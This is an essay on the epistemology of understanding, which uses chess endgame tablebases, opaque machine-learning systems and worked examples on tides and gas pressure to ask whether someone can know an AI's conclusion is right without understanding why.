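# Knowing That an AI's Conclusion Is Right Without Understanding Why

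## What is the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why?

A person can know that something is true without understanding why. Most people who live by the sea know that it usually rises and falls twice a day, but few could explain why it does so twice rather than once. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, treat knowing and understanding as different achievements. The difference matters in practice when a computer produces a conclusion that people can confirm by a machine-checked proof, a test or a long track record, but nobody can explain why it is correct. Chess had a clear example of this well before the current generation of AI systems.

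An endgame tablebase is a database of chess positions with only a few pieces left on the board. For each position, it contains the result with best play on both sides and, in most versions, the number of moves needed to reach it. In 2012, computer scientists at Moscow State University used the Lomonosov supercomputer to solve every position with up to seven pieces, including kings, by exhaustive search. There were more than 500 trillion, according to ChessOK's *Welcome to the online 7-man tablebases*. In one of them, White can force checkmate in 549 moves, but no faster against perfect defence.

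The number needs a small correction. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes such tables, points out in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) that White promotes a pawn to a knight after only six moves, and that the difficulty lies in the ending that follows, queen and knight against rook, bishop and knight. He prefers to count moves to "conversion", the next capture, promotion or mate. By that count, he and Yakov Konoval had already found a 517-move win with the same pieces in 2006. As of 2022, his longest win with eight pieces took 584 moves.

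People who have played through these sequences do not claim to understand them. In *An ultimate Steel King*, an instalment of his online chess diary, Tim Krabbé (2006) called the play in an earlier 330-move win "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful" and noted that White's knight stays on one square for 76 moves in the middle of it. The chess blogger Rocky64 wrote in *Eight-piece tablebases*, an account of Bourzutschky's later work, that the solution of a 400-move win "defies human understanding". Nobody doubts that such moves work, but a grandmaster is hardly better placed than a beginner to say why.

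### Knowing that, knowing why, understanding why

In a much easier chess ending, king and rook beat a lone king in at most sixteen moves. Someone who has read this in a book *knows that* it is so, because she has a true, well-supported belief. If she has also read that the rook pens the enemy king into a shrinking part of the board while her own king helps to push it to the edge, she *knows why*, in the sense that she can give a correct answer to the question. To *understand why*, she must also grasp what makes it so, well enough to explain it and to say what would change if the causes or reasons were different. For example, she could explain that a bishop could not replace the rook, because a bishop reaches squares of only one colour and the lone king can always find safety on the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this extra ability is anything more than another piece of knowledge.

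Nearly all philosophers in this debate agree that understanding why requires truth. *Understanding in Epistemology*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. Even if his explanation is coherent, he does not understand why the house burned down.

*Understanding a subject* is broader still. Jonathan Kvanvig called it objectual understanding because the verb takes an object, as in "she understands politics" or "he understands rook endings". Stephen Grimm suggests thinking of that object as a system whose parts depend on one another in various ways. A student who memorises many facts from a textbook knows a great deal but may understand almost nothing of the subject. Someone who memorised part of the seven-piece tablebase would be an extreme case.

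People know that White has a 549-move win, but they don't understand why. They cannot explain the win more briefly than by listing the variations, and they cannot predict which small change to the position would spoil it.

Every entry in a tablebase follows by strict logic from the rules of chess, so a complete derivation of the win exists on disk. That gives some reason to think the list of variations is itself the answer, with nothing more to understand. But on most accounts, understanding also requires *grasping*, a mental act or ability that goes beyond believing a correct explanation. Philosophers disagree about what a person grasps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out Jaegwon Kim's distinction between two views. Explanatory internalists hold that we grasp a logical relation among statements. For example, the statement that a metal bar rusted follows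 from statements about the moisture in the air, the composition of the bar and a law that connects them. Explanatory externalists hold that we grasp a relation in the world itself, such as the moisture causing the rust. On either view somebody has to see the connection, and nobody can see it in the derivation on disk, because nobody can hold the derivation in mind or find a pattern in it.

Robert Nozick wrote that explanation shows a thing's actual connections with other things, while understanding places it in a network of possibilities. In the chess case, a tablebase user can explore that network one position at a time. She can move the black king one square, look up the new position and find that it is a draw. But each look-up gives her only another bare result, and after a thousand of them she may be no nearer to saying what the winning positions have in common.

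### Why philosophers distrusted understanding, and came back to it

Grasping why something is true can sound like just a feeling, the click of "now I see", and this worried the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. He observed in 1966 that a poor explanation may resolve someone's perplexity and still be inadequate for science, which needs accounts that bear clearly on experience and can be tested objectively. Conspiracy theorists also strongly feel that they understand. In 1851 the chess analysts Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight can hold out against two bishops by setting up a defensive fortress. This was an intelligible account of why the ending should be a draw, but tablebases later showed that the bishops generally win.

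Hempel's worry counts against the feeling of understanding, as defenders of understanding largely conceded. Michael Friedman answered in 1974 that something can have a psychological element without being merely subjective. Knowledge involves belief, which is psychological, but few people think this makes knowledge merely subjective. Henk de Regt later distinguished the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This is a good reason to define understanding why by what a person can do. Other people can check whether she explains the matter and answers "what if?" questions correctly, without relying on how she feels.

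Epistemologists had neglected understanding more than they had distrusted it. Many scholars of ancient philosophy now think that the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because Plato and Aristotle reserved it for a systematic grasp of causes and principles. Modern epistemologists concentrated on whether someone knows a single proposition, such as that it is raining. They may have done so because of scepticism, or because of the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when people badly needed to tell good claims from bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the return of understanding at the end of the twentieth century to several writers with different motives. Catherine Elgin argued that the great achievements of science and art make little sense if they aim only at knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, who thinks of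 intellectual virtues as excellences of the mind, thought it one-sided to study only knowledge when people also value understanding and wisdom. Kvanvig argued that understanding is worth more than any of its parts, such as truth or justification, and that knowledge is not.

### Relying on a source

Almost everyone who knows about the 549-move win knows it by *testimony*, which means believing something because another person or source reports it. Testimony can support a *justified belief*, which is a belief held on good grounds, because those grounds can be reasons to trust the source. A player who has never examined the position can therefore have excellent grounds for believing that White wins.

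*Acceptance* is a different attitude, a willingness to use a claim as a premise in reasoning and action, whether or not one fully believes it. Physicists accept the ideal gas law in this sense, since they calculate with it while knowing that no real gas has exactly the properties it describes. Correspondence chess has officially accepted tablebases since 2014, when the international federation began letting players claim a win or a draw based on a six-piece tablebase. It extended the rule to seven pieces in 2020.

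In ordinary tournament chess, either player may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a win that needs 517 moves to reach its first capture is in practice a draw. The Lomonosov endgame tables leave this rule out. Someone who accepts a "White wins" result from the tables without knowing this has a true conclusion but will misapply it.

The standard definition of *opacity* comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote in 2009 about computer simulations. Buijsman and Durán (2024) quote it in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter to knowledge. A program may therefore be opaque to its user but not to its programmer, or opaque today but not next year. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence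 on Scientific Knowledge*, describes a scale that he and Paul Grünke built on this definition. A process is opaque if someone does not know all the relevant elements, essentially opaque if that person cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if no one can.

### Three things a person may fail to understand

"Nobody understands it" can mean at least three things about a machine's conclusion: people may not understand *why the conclusion is true*, *how the system reached it*, or *why the system is reliable*, that is, why its conclusions tend to be true. Buijsman and Durán draw part of this distinction when they separate explanations of a model's process from explanations of the phenomenon the model predicts. Reliability should be treated separately because people can understand it without understanding the other two, and because much of their reliance on such systems depends on it.

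In the chess case, knowing that a conclusion is true, knowing how the system reached it, and understanding why it is true are clearly different things. The computer first marks every position in which Black is checkmated. It then marks each position from which White can move straight into one of these, and next each position in which every move open to Black leads to a marked one. It keeps working backwards in this way, one half-move at a time, until a round adds no new positions. The same procedure finds Black's wins, and any position still unmarked is a draw. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow this procedure in a few minutes, and so can understand how the system reached its conclusion.

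It is equally clear why the method is reliable. It covers every position and every defence, and each mark follows from earlier marks and the rules of the game. Only a programming error or a hardware fault could make the result wrong, and there are checks for both. Programmers test whether each entry agrees with the entries for the positions one move later, and others have recomputed the tables from scratch. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the longest win in a separate seven-piece set, which volunteers finished in 2018, lasted 1,034 half-moves. That is 517 moves, the length Bourzutschky and Konoval had reported twelve years earlier. None of this explains why White wins this position and not one that looks just like it.

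Whether the tablebase is opaque in Humphreys's sense depends on what counts as a relevant element of the process. If every entry counts, it is opaque to all of us, because no person could read 500 trillion entries. If the relevant element is the rule that produced the entries, it is not opaque at all. The second reading seems better for judging reliability, since we can check any doubtful entry with the same simple rule. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, are different because their size is only part of what makes them hard to understand. Boge notes that even in rather small networks, which a person could inspect in full, it is not initially clear what the individual units contribute or how the network as a whole arrives at its prediction.

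AlphaFold 2, an AI system, predicts the folded shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids, and its predictions are accurate for almost all proteins. Why a given protein folds as it does remains an open question, and the network has too many adjustable weights for anyone to trace a prediction through them. But researchers have a partial account of why the system is reliable. Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues, whom Buijsman and Durán cite, attribute its success to an essentially complete library of known structures for single protein domains, which means the system is seldom given anything far from its training data.

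An explanation of why a method works is useful because it indicates where the method may fail. Stephan Rasp and colleagues trained a neural network to replace part of a climate model, and it was highly accurate on the test data. But it failed at temperatures beyond those in its training data, in this case when sea-surface temperature rose by more than 4 kelvins. A track record collected below that limit would not have revealed the failure.

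Boge writes that many machine-learning methods are accepted because of benchmark results or simply because they work in practice, and that it remains unclear why they work so well. So people may know that a system is reliable without understanding why, just as they may know that a conclusion is true without understanding why. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that reliability is enough to justify belief in a simulation's result, and that past successes, testing and expert knowledge can all be evidence of reliability. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado hold that science also requires grounding in established theory.

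### Conclusions beyond human reach

A conclusion is *superhuman* here when the conclusion or its grounds are beyond what anyone can currently work out or follow. This depends on the conclusion and its grounds, not on the general abilities of the system that produced it. A program far stronger than any human player may choose a move that isn't superhuman, because its point is obvious once someone sees it.

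"At present" belongs in the definition because people sometimes come to understand later why a conclusion is right. In ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*, the boy Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy in his head in bed and proved it the next morning with flawless play against the computer. Nunn (2013), a prolific author on endgames, used the Lomonosov tables to revisit the positions in a classic book on rook endings. He found that counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common and that experts had overlooked several types of finesse, and he could describe what they had missed. Nobody has done anything comparable for the 549-move win.

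Whether a chess player believes in that win without understanding it hardly matters to anyone else. Other conclusions affect people who had no part in accepting them, and they may want reasons. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity as the inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for the decision-maker or responsible agent. A process that a specialist could reconstruct in a year may still be opaque to an official who must decide this afternoon. The official must be answerable, meaning open to a demand for reasons and able to give them, and accountable, meaning someone whom others can fittingly blame, credit or sanction for what was done. Responsible reliance means acting on a source's conclusion in a way that meets one's duties to those the action affects. Does a person who accepts a conclusion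 that nobody understands owe those people an understanding of why it is true, of how the system reached it or of why the system is reliable, or only good grounds for believing it?

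## Is understanding why just another piece of knowledge?

The traditional answer is yes. On this view, to understand why a fact *p* holds is to know that *p* because of *q*, where *q* is its cause or reason. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, names Aristotle as the view's most prominent defender and gives the example of a cook who understands why her eyes are watering if she knows that it is because she is chopping onions. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton also thought that a person who understands has only some further knowledge about causes, not a special "super-knowledge".

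If the traditional view is right, an AI system that reliably reports the cause along with the answer gives its user understanding as well as knowledge. Otherwise, she could have a correct explanation of everything the system told her and still lack understanding.

Understanding why something happened seems to require the same things as knowledge. Someone who understands why a house burned down accepts some account of the fire, has good reasons for it, and is right about it. These match the belief, justification and truth that philosophers traditionally require for knowledge. Most philosophers of science therefore took it for granted that understanding is a kind of knowledge, but the epistemologists Zagzebski, Kvanvig, Elgin and Pritchard denied it.

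### The child and the faulty wiring

Pritchard's best-known argument against the traditional view, from 2010, uses a story about a father and son whose house has burned down because of faulty wiring. The father understands why the house burned down. When his young son asks, he tells him that it was the wiring. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he hardly understands why the house burned down. But he got the right answer from someone he has good reason to trust, so he knows that the house burned down because of the wiring. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why it burned down.

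Adults are often in the boy's position. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes driving a 1991 Volkswagen to a garage because none of its gauges work. The mechanic tells him the ignition switch is bad. Grimm now has excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the gauges to fail, but he cannot see how it could.

Defenders of the traditional view have several replies. One is that the boy doesn't really know why the house burned down. Hannon notes that Grimm himself later said this about Pritchard's case. An anonymous referee of Grimm's paper suggested another reply, that the driver does understand something, because he can now say that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been sound. The mechanic would then differ from him only in degree. Grimm had some sympathy with this. He thought that anyone who understands a statement of the form "A because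 of B", rather than just repeating it, must already have a little of the mechanic's ability.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that it sounds wrong to say "I understand why the house burned down, but I don't know why". This is evidence that understanding why requires knowing why, but not that knowing why is enough for understanding. Pritchard's boy is supposed to know without understanding, and it doesn't sound odd to say "he knows why it burned down, but he doesn't really understand why".

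So the boy lacks something that matters, whether or not we say that he "knows why", but it might still be knowledge of another sort. Hannon argues that the case shows at most that one type of understanding is not the same as one type of knowledge, knowing that some statement is true. The boy may lack *know-how*, the knowledge of how to do something.

### Who deserves the credit?

Pritchard also claims that understanding is always a *cognitive achievement*, a success due mainly to a person's own abilities. Knowledge often isn't one. In an example of Jennifer Lackey's that he discusses, a visitor to Chicago comes to know where the Sears Tower is by asking a passer-by, but the passer-by deserves most of the credit. According to Pritchard, nobody can get understanding so easily. It requires either overcoming some obstacle or using significant cognitive ability, and he thinks this is why we would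 rather understand than merely know.

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, objects with another house fire. He imagines coming home to find his house burned down, and the fire chief, who has investigated carefully, tells him that the wiring caused it. He now shares the chief's understanding. But if the chief had mistakenly blamed a stray cigarette, Grimm would have believed that just as readily, so the credit seems to belong to the chief. Adam Carter and Emma Gordon similarly object that someone who sees that the tumble-dryer has stopped because it is unplugged understands why it has stopped, and this takes no great ability.

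Grimm thinks Pritchard's claim can hold in a narrower form. He distinguishes *subjective understanding*, which is grasping an account that makes sense of one's own experience, from *objective understanding*, which also requires the account to be accurate. A believer in astrology may have only subjective understanding, because he may see clearly how events depend on the stars according to his model. On this view, the householder deserves credit for grasping the chief's account, and the chief deserves credit for its accuracy.

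In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates guides a slave boy through a geometrical proof so patiently that the boy's grasp of it may owe more to Socrates than to the boy. A student who follows a proof with a patient AI tutor could likewise come to really understand it but deserve little credit for doing so. Whether a person understands something therefore seems to be a separate question from whether she has earned that understanding.

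### Fire officers and luck

Pritchard's other argument is about luck. Since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, most epistemologists have held that a justified true belief is not knowledge if it is true only by luck. For example, someone may look at a clock at two in the afternoon and correctly conclude that it is two o'clock, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she doesn't know the time.

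Pritchard describes a man who comes home to find his house on fire and asks someone in a fire officer's uniform what caused it. The person correctly answers that it was faulty wiring. In one version, the person in the uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party and has made the answer up. Pritchard holds that the man neither knows nor understands why the house is burning. In the other version, the man happens to ask the only real fire officer in a crowd of party-goers in the same costume, any of whom would have given him a false answer. Pritchard calls this *environmental luck*, because the man gets his answer from a real fire officer but could very easily have asked the wrong person. In this case, Pritchard holds that the man understands why the house is burning but doesn't know why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, if environmental luck destroys knowledge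 but not understanding, then understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

Kvanvig went further, holding that a reader who by luck picks the one accurate book about the Comanche, a Native American people, from a shelf of bad ones can understand why they once dominated the southern plains without knowing why. In a later example, a reader's dyslexia miraculously turns all the errors in a history book into truths, and he thought that even this reader could understand. On his view, understanding depends on whether the reader's beliefs are true and fit her own evidence, and whether she sees how they are connected.

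The philosopher Alison Hills separates understanding from knowledge in another way. She imagines a student who can explain very well why Napoleon was a great general. A teacher he trusts irrationally dislikes Napoleon and so tells him that Napoleon was not a great general, but the student ignores the teacher. Hills thinks the student still understands but no longer knows, because he ignored what was, as far as he could tell, good evidence against his view. Hannon instead finds it more natural to say that the student only thinks he understands.

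Grimm answers Kvanvig and Zagzebski together. Zagzebski had claimed that understanding is *transparent*, meaning that nobody can understand something without also understanding that she does. Grimm imagines someone who finds her refrigerator warm and its cord unplugged, and thinks she understands why it stopped working. In fact there was a short circuit, and somebody pulled the plug afterwards for fear of fire, but her mistake feels the same to her as understanding would.

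He then argues that luck can undermine understanding too. In one example, the CIA has slipped a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping into a table and knocking over a vase, and by chance this is really happening in front of him. His explanation is correct, but the drug could as easily have made him see a cat or a Frisbee instead. In another, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut, which shatters. As a trick, he usually heats the anvil so that the chestnuts explode on their own just as he strikes. This time the anvil is cold, and the hammer does shatter the chestnut. Becky gives the right cause, but she would have been wrong on almost any other visit. Grimm denies that either of them understands what happened.

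The remaining case is the real fire officer among the impostors, where a good source is surrounded by bad ones. Grimm points out that opinions about knowledge are unsteady in such cases. John Hawthorne imagined six children who each pick a book at random to look up the capital of Austria, and only one of the books has the right answer. When he asked people which child knew the capital, they tended to name the one whose book said Vienna. If that child had first read and believed twenty other books full of falsehoods, we would be less willing to say that he knew. Grimm thinks we would also be less willing to say that a reader in that position understood what the one good book explained. He claims that knowledge and understanding "sway together", which doesn't require luck to always destroy both.

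Daniel Wilkenfeld, Dillon Plunkett and Tania Lombrozo tested a version of this in 2018. As Hannon reports, they gave each participant one of four stories about Becky and asked some to rate her knowledge and others her understanding. Her belief was true in the ordinary way in one story, false in another, and true by luck in the other two, because of the blacksmith's trick in one and a hallucination in the other. Ratings of knowledge and understanding did not differ significantly in any story. This supports Grimm's view that the two go together. But luck also made little difference to either rating, which counts against his claim that Becky fails to understand. Such experiments mainly show how people use the words, and people here don't seem to use them as either Pritchard or Grimm does.

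Luck is therefore a weak basis for separating understanding from knowledge. The case of the boy is stronger because it does not depend on luck. His father is a good source, nobody nearby is misleading him, and he still doesn't understand.

### What grasping adds

Grimm accepted that the traditional view was missing something, although he still called understanding a kind of knowledge. Believing a statement is a matter of assenting to it. Grimm describes a student who assents when her teacher tells her that a certain proof explains a theorem, and again when the teacher tells her that the key is that one number is divisible by another. She could assent to every step of the proof in this way and still not see how the theorem depends on what the teacher has told her.

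To explain what it takes to see how an effect depends on its cause, Grimm draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who emphasises the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can grasp a baseball by taking hold of it, or a simple system of levers by moving one and watching what the others do. In his entry for *The Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, Grimm suggests that mental grasping is more like working the levers. Suppose you learn from a reliable witness that a woman's coffee spilled because her knee knocked the table. If you can't say whether a harder knock would also have spilled it, or whether the coffee would have stayed in the cup without any knock, you know the cause but have not grasped how the spill depended on it.

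Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, develops this with *causal maps*, an idea he takes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues. The coffee map has a point for each factor that might matter: the position of the knee, the time of day, the music in the café and the colour of the cup. Only the knee has an arrow leading to the spill. Each point stands for something that can vary, so Grimm calls such maps "mobile". To take one up properly, a person must be able to anticipate how changing one factor would or would not affect the others. Someone who accepts the map only because an expert vouches for it does not yet understand what it represents. Grimm thinks the same account covers large subjects, such as how the US House of Representatives works, because they involve more relations of dependence of the same kind.

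In 2006 Grimm compared understanding why with knowing that two plus two is four. A person can believe this because an authority says so, or she can also see that it must be so, and both are ways of knowing it. In the later entry, he treats the ability to see how the parts of a system depend on one another as a kind of know-how. But he notes that people can seemingly acquire know-how by luck. If Paul can fix a computer, he knows how to fix it, even if he picked up the skill by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement, which Grimm repeats in 2015, that a grasp must have a reliable connection to the world. There he insists that someone who gets a correct explanation from reading animal entrails does not understand.

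Hills calls the extra ability *cognitive control*. Where *q* is the reason why *p*, her list of what a person who understands can do has six items:

1. follow an explanation of why *p* that someone else gives;
2. explain why *p* in her own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, where a slightly different reason, *q′*, supports a slightly different conclusion, *p′*;
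5. give *q* as the right explanation when she learns only that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the right explanation when she learns only that *p′*.

The list is stricter than Grimm's view in one respect, because it includes putting the explanation into words. Grimm has argued that someone can understand why without being able to do that.

Some philosophers don't think these abilities set understanding apart. Emily Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. For example, I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green. Kareem Khalifa says that the abilities in understanding are "especially unspecial", since scientists already use them whenever they test explanations and rule out bad ones. This may well be true of scientists, but the boy tested no explanations and ruled none out. He lacks these abilities even if they are ordinary.

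### Can one person tell another into understanding?

If understanding is an ability, it ought to be hard to pass on by testimony. I can give you my knowledge that the next train leaves at 4:15 just by telling you, but a teacher who explains type 2 diabetes to a class cannot be sure that anyone will understand it as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations of this difference. Zagzebski holds that a person can only grasp something first-hand, while Hills holds that understanding is hard to transmit because skills in general are.

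On the other side, Grimm (2020) gives a simple example. You arrive late for a meeting, I ask why, and you say "traffic". I now seem to understand why you are late, and I learned it as directly as I would have learned the time of a train. Kenneth Boyd argues that testimony can give understanding in this way whenever the hearer already has the right "conceptual scaffolding", and Federica Malfatti takes a similar line. Even if each person has to do their own understanding, that does not seem to be an obstacle in itself. Allan Hazlett notes that each person also has to do their own believing, and knowledge still passes from one person to another. Xingming Hu argues that knowing a cause already brings a low degree of understanding, so testimony can transmit at least that much. If Sliwa is right that understanding why is the same as knowing why, then testimony can transmit understanding why whenever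 it can transmit knowledge why.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. "Traffic" is enough because the hearer already knows how traffic delays people. She could tell you that you would have been on time on an empty road, and that leaving an hour earlier might have helped. The boy in the burned house is also given one fact, but he has nothing to connect it to. If someone explained current and heat to him, perhaps with a demonstration, "wiring" would probably be enough. Even Hills could accept this, since the boy would then have the abilities on her list, though he would have acquired most of them by practice.

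This is less encouraging where a machine's conclusion is beyond anyone's current understanding. Nobody has the background concepts to understand the 549-move win from a one-line explanation, the way a colleague understands "traffic." An AI system would first have to teach people those concepts, if there are any that humans can learn.

### One question in five stages

To compare these theories, suppose a woman who has just moved to the coast asks an AI system how often high tide comes. The system replies that it comes about twice a day. She confirms this in the harbour's records, so she knows it is true. All the theories agree that she doesn't yet understand why.

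She then asks for the cause, and the system tells her that the Moon's gravity pulls unevenly on the Earth. On the traditional view, she now understands why there are two high tides a day, provided she knows that this is the cause. Pritchard, discussing almost the same example, says that someone who learns from a reliable source that the Moon's pull causes the tides knows why they rise and fall, but would naturally keep asking questions until she had "a proper explanatory grip on how cause and effect are related". Our newcomer can repeat what the system told her, but she can't say why there is a high tide on the side of the Earth facing away from the Moon.

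At the third stage, the system gives her a derivation. The Moon attracts each kilogram of matter at a distance *x* with a force of *GM/x²*, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the Moon's mass. The Earth as a whole responds to the pull at its centre, which is *GM/d²*, where *d* is the distance between the centres of the Earth and Moon. Water on the near side is closer to the Moon by the Earth's radius, *r*, so the pull on it is *GM/(d − r)²*, which is larger. Water on the far side is further away by the same amount, so the pull on it is *GM/(d + r)²*, which is smaller. Because *d* is about sixty times *r*, both differences come to roughly 2*GMr/d³*. The near water therefore moves ahead of the Earth towards the Moon, and the far water lags behind it. This makes two bulges, and as the Earth turns, each coast passes through both of them in about a day. (The derivation ignores coastlines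 and the depth of the sea, which greatly affect real tides, though on Elgin's view understanding need not be strictly true.)

The newcomer checks every line and finds no mistake. This puts her well ahead of Grimm's student, who accepted each step on trust, because she has seen for herself that each line follows from the one before. But someone can check an approximation in algebra without noticing which quantity the whole argument depends on. Grimm cites Lewis Carroll's fable of the Tortoise, who willingly writes down that if the premises are true the conclusion must be true, but never sees that the conclusion follows. Similarly, the newcomer may accept the derivation as a whole without seeing how its conclusion follows.

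At the fourth stage, she can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tide would be an eighth as high, because the height of the tide falls with the cube of the distance. If the Moon pulled equally on every part of the Earth, there would be no tide, however strong the pull was.

Finally, she can work out a new case, the size of the tide raised by the Sun. She knows that tides depend on the difference in gravitational pull across the Earth, which is proportional to mass divided by the cube of distance. The Sun is about 27 million times as massive as the Moon and 389 times as far away, and 27 million divided by 389 cubed is about 0.46. The Sun's tide should therefore be a little under half the size of the Moon's, as it is. Someone who knew only that gravity causes the tides might expect the Sun's tide to be enormous, because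 the Sun's pull on the Earth is nearly 180 times the Moon's. The newcomer can also explain why high tides are highest around new moon and full moon, when the Sun and Moon line up with the Earth and their effects add up.

| What she has | Traditional view | Pritchard | Grimm | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Knows that; doesn't understand why | Knows that; doesn't understand why | Knows that; doesn't understand why | Knows that; doesn't understand why |
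| The cause | Understands why | Knows why; doesn't understand why | At most a trace of understanding | Knows why; doesn't understand why |
| A derivation she has checked | Understands in more detail | Probably understands, if she sees how the pull produces two tides | Checking alone is not enough | Has the first ability and probably the third |
| Answers to what-if questions | Needed no such test | Understands | Understands, even if she can't put it into words | Understands only if she can also explain it herself |
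| A new case | Has learned something further | Understands more widely | Understands more widely | Has the whole list |

Some of these entries are inferences from what the philosophers say about other examples. Pritchard's verdict on the derivation, for instance, depends on how much his "explanatory grip" requires. If it only means seeing how a cause leads to its effect, the newcomer may have it as soon as she has worked through the algebra. Grimm and Hills would first want to see what she can do with the derivation.

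Even that test can mislead unless she works out the what-if answers herself. If she asks the system again and repeats its output, she is like a tablebase user who looks up one chess position after another.

Even if the derivation brings her no understanding, checking it still makes her less dependent on the system. Suppose the system is unreliable and its remark about the Moon was a lucky guess. On Grimm's account, she could get neither knowledge nor understanding from the remark alone. But once she has checked the derivation, she no longer depends on the system for the reasoning, only for the starting points, such as the law of gravity and the distance to the Moon, and she can look those up elsewhere.

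## Can a simplified explanation give real understanding?

The newcomer's derivation of the tides ignores coastlines and the depth of the sea, so it describes an ocean that doesn't exist. She still seems to understand why the tide comes in twice a day. Scientists routinely use such deliberate distortions, which philosophers call *idealizations*. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, mentions frictionless planes in physics, perfectly rational agents in economics and infinite populations in biology. Her example from outside science is the London Underground map, which shows tangled, rarely straight tunnels as neat lines.

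Anyone explaining a neural network's output has to simplify, since the largest networks have hundreds of billions of connections. So it matters how a strictly false account can help someone understand, and when it only seems to help.

### Elgin's felicitous falsehoods

Catherine Elgin thinks that a person understands a subject through a whole account of it, whose statements, models and methods support one another, and that it is a mistake to check the account one statement at a time. The account has to fit the evidence, which rules out astrology, however coherent it is. The person has to be able to use the account to reason about cases that nobody has explained to her. She must also be able to endorse it on reflection, which means that she has checked it against the evidence and her other commitments, finds it at least as reasonable as any available alternative, and could defend it to other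 people who study the subject.

An account can meet all these conditions and still contain what Elgin calls *felicitous falsehoods*, which are untrue but bring out features that matter. A paint card is similar. It is the wrong size and shape for a wall, but it shows the colour, and its size and shape don't mislead anyone choosing paint. According to Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Elgin regards idealizations as an essential part of scientific understanding that scientists should not expect to eliminate.

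Elgin therefore replaces belief with acceptance. If understanding required physicists to believe every part of their account, they could not use the ideal gas law to understand real gases. *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) quotes her remark that understanding involves "knowing how to wield one's commitments to further one's epistemic ends".

Other philosophers, known as moderate factivists, allow some falsehoods in an account's peripheral claims but insist that its central claims be true. They include Jonathan Kvanvig, Moti Mizrahi, Adam Carter and Emma Gordon. The usual argument for a truth requirement is that, without one, we would have to count some discredited theories as good explanations, such as the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Páez also notes that dropping the requirement is more controversial for understanding why something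 is so than for understanding a whole subject.

### Two explanations of gas pressure

The ideal gas law states that *PV = NkT*, where *P* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature and *k* a constant of nature. It explains why halving the volume of a gas at a steady temperature doubles its pressure.

One way to derive the ideal gas law starts from the false assumption that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Each molecule can then be anywhere in the container, regardless of where the others are. The number of possible positions for one molecule is proportional to the container's volume, *V*, so the number of arrangements of all *N* molecules is proportional to *Vᴺ*. Entropy is *k* times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements, so the part that depends on volume is *Nk* ln *V*. Pressure equals temperature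 multiplied by the rate at which entropy rises with volume. That rate is *Nk/V*, so *P = NkT/V*.

Physicists can also put the forces between molecules back in, which gives the virial equation, *PV = NkT*(1 + *BN/V* + *CN²/V²* + …), where *B* and *C* depend on the temperature and the kind of gas. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and normal air pressure, the first correction is about half a per cent. As the gas gets thinner, the corrections shrink towards zero. But at a little over 60 atmospheres, carbon dioxide at room temperature turns into a liquid, which could not happen if its molecules did not attract one another.

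A moderate factivist can say that the physicist's central claim is true, because forces between the molecules make almost no difference at low pressure, and that "there are no forces" is just a convenient way to put it. A defender of Elgin can reply that the false assumption is central to the account, since the derivation begins with it. Sullivan, following the philosopher Michael Strevens, adds that the idealization is worth keeping even though physicists know how to remove it, because the more accurate equation obscures which factors matter. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since both sides think that the physicist understands the gas and would say that she stops understanding it if she applies the law at 60 atmospheres.

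Isaac Newton's explanation in the *Principia* of 1687 is an older and harder test. He showed that a gas of motionless particles would also double its pressure at half the volume if each particle repelled its nearest neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. If the particles are a distance *d* apart, the force is proportional to 1/*d* and acts over an area of *d²*, so the pressure is proportional to 1/*d³*. Since the volume per particle is *d³*, the pressure is inversely proportional to the volume. Newton left it to others to find out whether gases really consist of such particles. They do not, and their pressure comes from moving molecules that strike the walls.

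Someone who relied on Newton's repelling particles would have a short, valid derivation of a correct result but still wouldn't understand why the pressure doubles. Moderate factivists can say this is because her central claim is false. Elgin's theory also seems to imply that she doesn't understand, because the false claim draws attention to a repulsion that does not cause the pressure. So even Elgin's theory requires some truth, since the features an idealization brings out must belong to the real thing and matter to the result.

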